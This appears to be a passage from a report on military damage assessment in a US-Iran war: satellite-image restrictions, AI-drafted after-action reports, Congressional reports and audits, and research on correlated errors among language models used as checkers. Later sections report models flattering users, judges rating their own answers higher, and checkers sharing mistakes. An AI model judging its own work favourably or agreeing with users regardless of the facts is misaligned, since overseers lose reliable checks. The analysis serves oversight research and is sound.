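The restriction therefore reveals little about the government's motive, because a picture that would help Iran can also embarrass Washington. Lair and Bill Greer, a former Maxar manager who co-founded the nonprofit Common Space, both guessed that the reason was embarrassment, but neither offered evidence from inside the government. The headline of Abdel-Ghani's article presents concealment as fact, but the article itself reports officials' fear that Iran would locate American troops. The critics' best evidence is that the restriction covers Gaza, since images of Gaza seem unlikely to endanger American bases in the Gulf. However, Planet's policy also covers allied forces, and the company had already delayed images of Gaza in 2023.

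### What journalists and aid groups lost

Reporters mainly lost time. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent verification matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while governments are still disputing what happened. The four-day delay alone was longer than that. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, told GIJN that without recent images his team had to qualify its findings until it could get visual confirmation (*Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War*, 2026).

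When asked about Minab, Hegseth said, "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." He had a point about the reason for the strike, which came out through leaks, but open sources did establish who carried it out.

Aid groups use the same images for other purposes. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on space security, told Space.com that people use them to follow refugees, find damaged places and monitor farming (*'It probably will start a precedent'*). The November report in The New York Times also mentioned using them to assess the needs of displaced people and the safety of their camps. A two-week delay may be worse for these users than for a historian of the war, because a camp can flood or fill up in a few days.

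Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, worried that investigators increasingly need expensive satellite images before people in power will believe them. Much of Airwars' evidence is local testimony. If officials treat testimony as worthless until satellite images confirm it, whoever controls the satellites can also delay acceptance of the testimony.

### Working without Planet

Investigators turned first to other sellers. Airbus, the European aerospace company, charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image, and resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany offer pictures from European, Asian and South American satellites. Those prices are manageable for an investigation of one oil depot, but pictures of 800 sites before and after the strikes, at $300 each, would cost as much as $480,000, more than most newsrooms can afford.

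The free alternative is Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation program. Its Sentinel-2 satellites take optical images in which each pixel covers, at best, a square ten meters on a side, so an apartment block fills several pixels but a tank fills less than half of one. Reporters used Copernicus images to find large-scale changes, such as the destruction of whole towns in southern Lebanon and a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometers near Iran's Kharg Island.

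Copernicus also has a radar satellite, Sentinel-1, which works at night and through cloud. Walls and roofs send back a fairly steady echo from pass to pass, and the echo changes when a building collapses. A program can measure the normal variation at each spot from prewar passes, then mark the places where later echoes fall outside that range. Bellingcat used a tool based on this radar to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) describes how The Economist applied the same approach in Ukraine and researchers at Oregon State University used it to estimate earthquake damage in Venezuela.

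This is the kind of automated damage assessment the military wants, done in public with data anyone can download. Other researchers can rerun it and dispute the result, which they cannot do with Maven. It is also much cruder. Bulldozers can produce the same change in the radar signal as a bomb, and a missile that goes through a roof and leaves the walls standing may produce very little. The radar also cannot show whether the building was a barracks or a clinic, or what weapon hit it. According to Abdel-Ghani, researchers who had combined Copernicus data with high-resolution American images of Gaza lost the ability to answer those questions.

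The free images are also delayed. On 29 October Bellingcat reported that Copernicus had been publishing images of Gaza, Israel and part of the West Bank about a day late since 28 March, with further restrictions over the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Gulf of Oman. According to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026), images of the two halves of Hebron taken on 26 October became available at different times, which delayed verification of reported destruction there. A week later the European Commission confirmed that it was restricting some images to protect European interests, but would not name the places.

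At least one of these delays was requested by the US. In July, as American forces resumed operations against Iran, the EU announced a delay for images of the Gulf of Oman at Washington's request, according to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone*. Two weeks later it withdrew the decision and declared it void without explaining why. A day's delay does little harm to a survey of bomb damage over months, but it shows that American requests can also affect access to the European alternative to American companies' images.

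### The count of damage at American bases

The most ambitious workaround used satellite images released by Iranian media. They showed more than a hundred strikes on bases and other sites in the region, many of which appeared in no public tally. Four reporters at The Washington Post laid these images over the latest high-resolution Planet pictures they could get, and checked them against the coarser Copernicus ones. The Iranian images appeared to be genuine. In a separate search of older Planet pictures, the reporters found ten damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian images had not shown.

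The Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than the US had acknowledged. They included several radar systems that warn of attacks. BBC Persian and The New York Times, among others, made their own estimates using similar methods.

Iran had a strong motive to exaggerate, so the comparison with other satellites matters. A forger would have had to invent damage that matched both the layout of each base and the blurred changes in the European Copernicus images. The count is probably too low, because the later Planet pictures were missing and Copernicus images would not show a hole in a small building. A damaged structure might be a command post or a storage tent, so the total doesn't measure how much the attacks weakened American forces. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that with newer Planet images they could have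 been more precise and fully confident that the Iranian pictures were real.

### No survey on the ground

No outside team appears to have examined the bombed military sites in Iran. The US and Israel fought mainly from the air and, unlike NATO in Kosovo, do not control the ground a survey team would have to visit. Iran's restrictions on Western media began before the war, in response to an uprising that started in December 2025.

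Iran's forces can inspect every crater, and their count of Iran's losses might be useful, as the Yugoslav army's count of its lost tanks proved to be in 1999. Iran's pictures of the American bases have also so far held up when checked. Outsiders would have to check any Iranian figures for Iran's losses in the same way, site by site, with images that are still partly withheld.

Access has also been poor on the other side of the Gulf, where governments have detained dozens of people to try to suppress pictures of Iranian drone attacks. But the US military can inspect its own bases at any time. A published survey of the 15 sites would show whether the Post's figure of 217 is too high or too low. The bases are also the only places in this war where the Pentagon has both satellite images and ground truth, so it could run its damage assessment software on the images and compare the output with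 what its engineers found on site.

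## After-action records, weapons tests and audits when AI drafts them

After a campaign, officers review what happened, officials report on it to Congress, and auditors go through the accounts. Language models now do some of the writing, and Pentagon officials say this saves huge amounts of time but don't say how often the output is wrong. There are also fewer people to check it. The Pentagon office that oversees weapons tests has lost most of its civilian staff since May 2025, and President Trump has dismissed most of the inspectors general at Cabinet departments.

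### Scoring an exercise in the Pacific

After an exercise or operation, a unit holds an after-action review to discuss what went well and what went badly. In exercises, trainers from the training center help with the review. They follow the unit in the field and write down what they see. They don't answer to the unit's commander, so they are an independent check, and they can report within hours.

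The Joint Pacific Multinational Readiness Center runs training exercises for the US Army in Hawaii, Alaska and the Philippines. Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Bourke describes the Data Assessment Tool he developed for the center in the Modern War Institute's *Updating the After Action Review*. A trainer who sees an artillery strike, for example, scans a code and fills in a short digital form. Software posts the report to the training staff within seconds and adds it to a list, which updates charts of losses, evacuation times and supply shortages. The tool cost nothing extra because it uses Microsoft programs that every Army account holder already had.

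The software is automation rather than AI. It moves numbers that people have typed, and Bourke wrote only that his team was taking steps to connect it to approved AI applications. But it addresses a problem he describes, that in many reviews events blur together and opinions drive the discussion. A commander who thinks his guns destroyed ten vehicles can see at once that the trainers recorded four.

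The charts can only be as accurate as the forms. A trainer can miss an event, and where there is no internet, trainers radio their reports to an operator who types them in. The hamlet ratings in Vietnam also depended on officers' reports, but a wrong entry in these forms is easier to catch because the unit was present and can object.

Sensors add a separate source of evidence. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers unlock the power of performance data* (2026) describes a database in which the Army Research Laboratory has combined trainers' written assessments with readings from instruments used in live exercises. The researchers want to find long-term trends and make it easier to experiment with AI. The data would also be good for testing a language model, because a tester could compare its account of a mock battle with what the instruments and trainers recorded. The Army doesn't mention a plan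 to do this.

### Language models in the lessons archives

The clearest documented case of AI writing after-action reports is at the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects observations from exercises and operations. It moved a collection called Quick-Fire to Vantage, the Army's data platform. *Transforming Lessons Learned* (Hillner, 2024), a web page with later updates, reports that by mid-2025 users could ask questions in ordinary language and get answers with links to the cited documents. The software could also summarize video and generate executive summaries and after-action reports. Hillner's account is promotional and gives neither an error rate nor the number of reports units have produced this way.

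The links are the most useful feature for checkers, as long as they lead to what somebody observed. Suppose a trainer notes that a battery shelled an empty hill, and the generated report leaves this out. If the model later relies on that report to answer a question about artillery accuracy, its answer will omit the miss but still cite a real source. Hillner does not say whether generated reports go back into the archive, so this may not happen. The risk is also smaller if the model searches the original observations, which Quick-Fire contains.

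NATO has been more candid about its own tool. Its Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) in Portugal manages an online portal with hundreds of reports and thousands of lessons. Before a 2024 exercise, a JALLC officer spent about a month searching the portal for material on logistics. According to JALLC's *The Explorer* (2025), the center then worked with NATO's communications agency on a prototype that answers such questions from a copy of the portal. In about three seconds, the prototype produces about four paragraphs and a list of the documents it used.

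The prototype can use only what people have submitted. When staff asked about maritime surveillance, the answer ended with a warning that there were few lessons on maritime topics. This helps readers because they know to look elsewhere. Users can also adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how freely the model words its answers. At a low temperature it stays close to the sources, and at a high one it may drift into other subjects.

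For fun, the staff asked whether NATO should operate battleships. The tool answered that its sources had nothing specific on them, but that NATO should operate them if they added to its capabilities and were part of a cooperative effort. When the staff asked follow-up questions, the tool listed things battleships can do, such as shelling targets on shore, and the staff could not tell which document this came from. It probably came from the model's training data rather than the archive. The error was harmless because no NATO country has used a battleship in over 30 years and everyone could see that the question was absurd, but an untraceable sentence about air defense would be harder to spot.

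JALLC recommends the tool as a quick introduction to an unfamiliar subject and a guide to the right documents, but says that its raw output needs a good deal of human work. That seems right, because the month of searching was mostly wasted effort and an analyst who then reads the documents loses little by skipping it.

The US Army is testing VICTOR, an application that answers soldiers' questions from the Army's manuals and lessons learned. The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) reported that a first group of soldiers and civilians began using it in August. Its chatbot draws on internal information from the wars in Ukraine and Iran, according to Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026). If a damage claim from Iran is wrong, soldiers could therefore learn it as a lesson. Experts also warned that such models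 tend to agree with the user. An officer who asks why a strike worked may get a list of reasons even if the strike failed.

Users can also be wrong about which records a tool contains. According to DefenseScoop, the Army sidelined VECTOR, a soldier-made AI tool that purportedly used historic promotion data to help troops prepare for evaluation boards. Officials said it did not have access to that data.

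### Reports to Congress in five hours

The reports that Congress requires from the Pentagon are one of the main ways legislators learn what the department is doing. Their number rose from about 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020 (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). At an event in Washington on 12 June 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said he could load the relevant papers into an AI tool and have it draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time.

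The tools are on GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Michael said the number of staff using commercial AI tools had grown from 80,000 that month to 1.5 million, or roughly 43 percent of the workforce.

Jacob Glassman, an official in Michael's directorate, gave a second example in April. According to Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, he told a short-staffed team that owed Congress a report to use GenAI.mil and "do the best you can". A week later the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. Glassman did not say which report it was, so outsiders cannot compare it with earlier ones. The praise also came from the team that submitted it, and a better-written report is not necessarily more accurate.

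AI could still plausibly save a lot of time, because many of these reports repeat the structure of last year's and their source documents already exist. Saving 195 hours on each of 1,400 reports would free more than 130 people for a year, but Michael gave only one example, and many reports must take less than 200 hours without AI. A decent draft this spring may also be more useful to Congress than a careful one next year.

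Drafting causes only part of the delay. Ars Technica cites a GAO finding that the Pentagon took three to six months to find each year's reporting requirements in the law and assign them to the right teams. Officials read the statutes almost line by line. GAO already uses language models to find and summarize the passages in new laws that require it to do audits. The Pentagon could presumably do the same, and the risk would be much lower than in drafting because anyone can compare the result with the statute.

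Little public information exists about how the Pentagon reviews the drafts. TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can* says that workers must review AI output before submitting it and are responsible for what they share, but names no policy. Ars Technica reported that the Pentagon's process for checking accuracy is unclear, and the department did not answer Rogelberg's request for comment. Ars Technica also notes that the consulting company KPMG withdrew a report on business uses of AI after outside researchers found false claims and other AI errors in its case studies.

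Michael's figure of five hours may not allow for a full review. Suppose a report contains 300 statements that could be checked against a source, at two minutes each. Checking them all would take ten hours, so if the five hours include the review, nobody has checked every statement. But a proper review would still leave most of the time saved. With 20 hours of checking added, the whole job would take 25 hours, 87.5 percent less than 200.

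According to TechRadar, Michael also argued that these reports are repetitive and that only a handful of people read them. That is probably true of most of them, but a figure in a little-read report can matter years later. Because the underlying strike records survived, GAO could challenge the F-117 hit rate that the Pentagon had given Congress.

Staff who write a report by hand ask other offices for figures and find that two do not match, or that someone has stopped collecting one. A model that drafts from a folder of papers can point out contradictions within the folder, possibly better than a tired official would, but it cannot learn about a figure that nobody put there. The official who loads the papers therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

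### The Pentagon's financial audit

The Pentagon has never passed a full financial audit. Congress wants a clean audit for fiscal year 2028 and has threatened funding cuts. CDO Magazine's *DOD Turns to AI to Fix Longstanding Audit Challenges* (2026) reports how Tom Harker, the deputy chief financial officer, hopes to meet that goal.

Auditors usually use substantive testing, in which they draw a large sample of transactions and ask for the documents that prove each one, such as the contract, invoice and delivery record. Harker said this was too slow for the deadline. The Pentagon already uses robotics and AI to gather documents and extract the financial details auditors need. It also plans to put more of its data on Advana, a platform that combines financial, personnel and logistics records, and to have AI search the transactions for discrepancies in days rather than months.

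That plan could strengthen the audit. With all its records on one platform, the Pentagon could run comparisons like SIGAR's check of the Afghan payroll every night, and auditors could rerun them.

The audited department's software now selects and reads the evidence for its auditors, which raises a question about independence. Clerks in the same department used to do this, so auditors already depended on the department, but the software's errors may be different. A tired clerk misreads an occasional invoice, while a program that mistakes the quantity ordered for the quantity delivered may do so on every invoice with that layout. Such an error may be easier to catch, since auditors who open a few dozen original invoices would see it repeatedly.

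Documents that agree can still be wrong. If somebody sold six of a depot's 40 engines, the invoices, the delivery notes and the database may all still list 40. An auditor would have to go to the depot and count the engines.

### A second opinion on weapons

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run the tests and write the initial evaluations. The office assesses their test plans, writes a separate evaluation that may differ from theirs, and reports to Congress every year. Its evidence comes largely from the services, but its interests differ from theirs because it is not trying to buy the weapon.

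In a memo of 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop work that the law did not require. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that made it harder for the department to get the best systems to troops quickly, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects. The figures below come from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, and the last row is calculated from them.

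| | Before the order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126, of which 106 filled | 30 |
| Weapons programs on the office's list | 173 | 83, if none were added |
| Programs per civilian employee | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The ratio understates the workload of the action officers, who assess individual programs, because the staff figures include administrators. It also leaves out military staff. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* reported 94 employees before the order, and 30 civilians and 15 service members after it, so its headline describes a smaller cut.

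The 90 programs removed from the list overstate the loss of oversight. Employees told GAO that some had ended or merged with other programs, and that the office had decided some no longer needed oversight. Cutting 96 posts would save about $29 million even at $300,000 each, so most of the promised $300 million would have to come from something else, perhaps contracts. Hegseth gave no breakdown when he announced the cuts.

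Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs in unfamiliar fields. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise. The officers also said the cuts increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings, and that the services might use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and a loss of secure rooms made classified work harder.

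A former senior defense official told Defense One that less safe equipment was unlikely, because the services do extensive testing of their own, and that he would worry more about a change in testing standards. His view is compatible with GAO's. A radar that fails under heavy jamming will fail whether or not the office reports it, but without that second opinion its crew may learn about the problem in combat. GAO's evidence for this risk is the judgment of action officers who had lost colleagues, and GAO did not identify a flawed weapon that had got through.

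GAO did not report that AI had replaced any of the staff. A language model could help 30 people get through more test reports, which might be worthwhile for routine programs. It would help much less with the problems the action officers described. An officer who does not understand electronic warfare cannot tell whether a summary of a jamming test has left out the important result, and no software could have read the test data during the two months when access was disrupted.

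### Inspectors general since January 2025

Trump has fired 11 of the 13 inspectors general at Cabinet departments, according to *Oversight diminished* (2026) by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on improving the federal government. One was Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, fired in January 2025. The Partnership found that in the six months to March 2026, the offices issued on average 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024. By the end of May, their staffs were 19 percent smaller than in December 2024.

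The drop in output may be partly temporary, since a government shutdown took up 43 of the 182 days in that half-year, although the Partnership mentions it only as a reason for late publication. But the three offices with the deepest staff cuts, at the Treasury and the departments of Education and Housing, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, at more than half, which suggests that the cuts matter too. A review of one building counts the same as a review of a whole program, and the averages don't show how the Pentagon's own office has done.

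That office still chooses difficult subjects. It openly criticized the department in its May 2026 report on civilian harm, and it is conducting two other reviews related to AI and targeting.

In June 2026 DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a check on whether officials had acted on recommendations from five earlier reports. Two concern quantum technology. The others cover language software at the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon's AI office, and the use of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. The Maven report, from February 2026, is classified, so the public will probably learn little about its recommendations. The inspectors plan to work in several offices, including Michael's. Checking whether officials acted on the recommendations does not measure how often an AI tool's labels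 or drafts are wrong.

The second review concerns American strikes on boats in the Pacific and the Caribbean that the administration says were smuggling drugs. AP's *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military's boat strikes in Latin America* (2026) reported that the strikes had killed at least 193 people by May and that the military had published no evidence that any of the boats carried drugs. The inspector general will examine whether commanders followed the six phases of the military's targeting cycle, which ends with an assessment of the result. The office began the review on its own initiative and will not consider whether the strikes were legal.

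Assessment will be the hardest phase to check. A boat that sinks in deep water takes its cargo with it, so there is usually no wreckage to inspect, as there was in Kosovo. The inspectors can read the classified intelligence behind each strike, which reporters cannot. They could compare it with what the few survivors say, or with any debris that crews recovered. Without either, the inspectors can establish whether officers followed the procedure, but probably not whether the officers were right about the boat.

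### How the Government Accountability Office uses AI

GAO works for Congress rather than the president, so Trump's dismissals did not affect it in the same way. It publishes a list of its AI uses, and by March 2026 it had five in operation. One searches audits of federal grant recipients and predicts where problems are likely. The others sort public comments by theme, turn documents into tables a computer can analyze, find audit requirements in new laws, and summarize GAO's staff survey. A language model for general use by auditors was a late-stage prototype.

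These are mostly tools for sorting and finding, and they address the problem of coverage that many earlier checkers could not solve. People can also see their errors. For example, an auditor who reads a comment will notice if the software has put it under the wrong theme.

GAO requires that a person review AI-generated content before it is used in an audit, and that the content rest on source material others can verify. GAO doesn't say in this guidance how much a reviewer must check, but even a modest sample can be useful. If software extracts 20,000 figures from scanned documents and gets one in 200 wrong, there are 100 errors. A reviewer who compares 300 randomly chosen figures with the originals has about a 78 percent chance of finding at least one error, and can then look for more.

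The rule is well suited to catching invented facts, like those that embarrassed KPMG, but is less useful when the source itself is wrong. If a Pentagon report to Congress contains an uncorrected AI error, a GAO tool may summarize the report faithfully, and the reviewer will find that the summary matches. GAO would catch the error only by checking the strike records, the test data or the depot itself, as it did with the F-117.

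### Shared records, platforms and models

At every stage, checkers share evidence with the people they check, mostly because both use the same records. There is much less evidence that both use the same AI model.

| Stage | Documented | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise reviews | Trainers' reports supply both the charts and the review | An AI summary replaces the trainers' own words |
| Lessons archives | The Army's software on Vantage answers questions and drafts after-action reports | The model answers from reports it drafted |
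| Reports to Congress | Officials draft reports with AI tools | Congressional staff or auditors summarize them with the same model |
| Financial audit | Pentagon software gathers documents and extracts details for the auditors | Auditors analyze the results with the same software |
| Weapons tests | The testing office relies on the services' tests | The services and the office use the same AI summary |
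| Inspector general | Inspectors rely largely on the records of the offices they examine | Inspectors use GenAI.mil, as other Pentagon staff do |

The possibilities in the right-hand column are plausible. Google and other companies agreed in 2025 to sell their AI tools to federal agencies at a discount, so the same few models are spreading through the government. GAO's public list gives the type of technique used, such as "large language model", but not who made the model. Sharing a model would make correlated errors likely, and researchers have measured how often even different models make the same mistakes.

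Palantir supplies the software for both Vantage and Maven, and an Army official told DefenseScoop that soldiers were building their own tools on both. The same company's software can therefore help run an operation and then help write up its lessons. The two systems do not necessarily share data or use the same model, but if someone copied a Maven record containing an error into Vantage, the error would look equally authoritative in both.

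A common platform can also help auditors who have a login, because they can open the original records without waiting for the department to send files, and can see what a summary left out. The benefit then depends on who can cut off their access. The Institute for Defense Analyses keeps the testing office's data under contract, and when the contract work stopped, the office had trouble getting to the data. GAO has asked whether the Pentagon should have its own repository. That would end the dependence on a contractor, but it could also give the department more control over the evidence its testing office reads.

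## Experiments on AI systems checking other AI systems

If auditors, trainers and inspectors use the same few language models as the offices they check, the value of their checks depends on how often AI systems make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this repeatedly since 2025, using exam questions, forecasts, legal problems, scientific papers and pairs of chatbot answers. None of these experiments used real military assessments, so the percentages they found do not apply directly to damage reports.

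### The arithmetic of undetected error

A second checker helps only when it makes mistakes on different items from the first. Suppose a force carries out 10,000 strikes, and the software that reads the images misjudges 10 percent of the strikes, or 1,000. Another program then writes the after-action record, and an audit tool reviews that record. Each of these later stages has some chance of repeating a mistake that reaches it.

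| Chance that a stage repeats a mistake | Errors left after the record | Errors left after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 360 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

This chance differs from the checker's own error rate. Suppose the audit tool also misjudges 10 percent of all strikes. If its mistakes are independent of the image software's, it repeats only about 100 of the software's 1,000 mistakes. If it misjudges exactly the same strikes, it repeats all of them. A test of the audit tool alone would give 90 percent accuracy in both cases, so an accuracy score does not show how much protection a checker adds.

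The example is simpler than real checking, where later checkers can introduce errors by overruling correct assessments. The mistakes that survive one check are also probably harder to spot than average, so the next checker will repeat a larger share of them. A real system in which each checker, tested separately, repeats 60 percent of the errors would probably leave more than 360 errors.

### How often two models make the same mistake

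*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons of language models' mistakes. It uses models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with an expected 13 percent.

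Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

The 60 percent here is a different measure from the 0.6 in the table because it covers only the questions that both models got wrong. Random guessing is also a lenient standard, because examiners make some wrong options tempting, and people choose them too.

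Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree often even if they have nothing in common, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On questions with four options, two unrelated models with 90 percent accuracy would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, so they would agree on about 81 percent. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible, 0.09 / 0.19, or a little under 0.5. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The published version also uses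 the probability each model gives to every option, so a pair split 51–49 and 49–51 counts as nearly identical.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and the cause remains unclear.

These models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, to choose the better of two chatbot answers in 400 cases with a trusted label. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. With an error rate of about 8 percent,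 this means that when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 percent of the time. The 60 percent figure is comparable to the invented 0.6 because, with only two answers to choose from, models that were both wrong always chose the same answer.

Labelling errors could account for part of the overlap. Each model was wrong on only about 32 of the 400 pairs, and any two models were wrong together on about 20. If people had mislabelled ten of those 20 pairs, half of the shared errors would actually be correct answers. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10 percent of the labels at random and found that the correlation among ten weaker judges hardly changed, but label errors matter more for judges that make few mistakes.

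### What another vote is worth

A standard formula treats *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also tested a panel of ten judges, using five small open-weight models (which anyone can download) with two styles of prompt each. Their average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier models, with a correlation of 0.56, were equivalent to 1.4.

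The most independent pairs combined a frontier model with a small one, and their errors had a correlation of 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Suppose a frontier model makes 800 mistakes in 10,000 judgments. Based on the published averages, a second frontier model would catch about 320 of them and wrongly dispute about 320 correct judgments. A small model would catch about 440 but wrongly dispute about 3,000. The small model is therefore the better check only if someone has time to review more than 3,000 disputes.

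Majority voting loses much of the benefit of whatever independence AI models have. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right. The best single model scored 90.5 percent, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, which let them outvote the models that were right.

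Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found the same limit with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.1 percent, so it understated how often all the models fail together. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Chen also trained software to predict which model would be right on each question, but it did hardly any better than always using the best model.

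These results are more discouraging for voting than for auditing. A vote has to produce an answer from the models alone, whereas an auditor can treat disagreement as a reason to look at the raw image or send someone to the site. When only one model is right, it is outvoted, but its disagreement can still prompt the auditor to check. An auditor who relies on disagreement will still miss mistakes that all the models share.

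Estimating numbers seems no easier for AI models than choosing answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates, a task closer to judging how many people a strike killed. On one set of questions, the correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. The models tended to be wrong in the same direction, so averaging their estimates would not fully cancel the errors. A second estimate is therefore more useful from a different model than from the same one, but much less useful than one from an independent estimator.

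*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher figure, a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the human range comes from other research and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Evidence that some models err differently

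*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the opposite of the usual pattern, in which the best models fail together. It measured how far models' responses departed from a standard on 62 tasks. The errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90. The low correlation comes from one pair of models and a small set of tasks, so it is better evidence that independent errors are possible than that they are common.

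A buyer who wants two models that make different mistakes would need some way to choose them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used file compression to measure how similar models are. If two models' answers compress into much less space together than separately, the texts share patterns. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models this way on open-ended prompts, then counted their shared mistakes on ten unrelated tests. The least similar pairs shared about half as many wrong answers beyond chance as the most similar pairs.

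The baseline also allowed for tempting wrong options, which answers one objection to the earlier studies. The association was modest but had the same direction on all ten tests, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. The method needs no answer key and could help an inspector general choose among models, but it would not show how many errors the chosen model repeats.

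### Models as judges

A checker may also grade another system's work, and it then tends to favor systems similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model correct, and 67 percent of those from a large Meta model. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Meta model 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

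Kim, Garg and colleagues explain how this can happen without anything like loyalty. A judge without an answer key compares each answer with the one it would have given. When both are wrong in the same way, it marks the answer correct, so it overrates weaker models. When a stronger model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the answer down. An audit tool weaker than the drafting tool it checks could therefore reject some of the draft's best corrections.

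The bias is strongest where the judge and the author are the same model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a panel of models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Every judge favored its own answer, including those whose answers were among the worst, and differences in answer quality did not explain the bias. Nor was it explained by whether the judges were told which model had written an answer, so removing names from a report would probably not eliminate the bias.

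A judge's preference for its own model family is harder to measure, because some families do write better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how a simple comparison can make that difference in quality look like bias. This is a reason for caution about the exact size of the effect, though Goel and colleagues found it even after controlling for accuracy.

### Errors that people had missed

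Other experiments show AI systems finding mistakes that qualified people had overlooked. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 published, peer-reviewed AI papers. One copy of the model looked for mistakes that could be verified objectively, such as wrong formulas or totals, and another screened the results for false alarms. The researchers checked the 316 possible mistakes flagged in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83 percent).

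The researchers inserted 90 mistakes into five of their own papers to find out how much the checker missed, and it found 60 percent of them. Most of the errors in the published papers were minor. The researchers also confirmed the flags themselves and chose the 60 papers from those with at least one potentially serious flag, so the 83 percent confirmation rate may not hold for other papers. A human reader could have found any of these errors with enough time, which suggests that the model's advantage was checking every formula, as few reviewers do.

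In one example, the checker caught a paper that gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the real figure was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the correct figure must have come from its training data. Training data can therefore help a checker as well as mislead it, but it would contain little about a recent, unpublicized strike.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI models. The scientists rated GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported 60 percent of the time, against 48 percent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the issues that the AI models raised did not appear in any human review.

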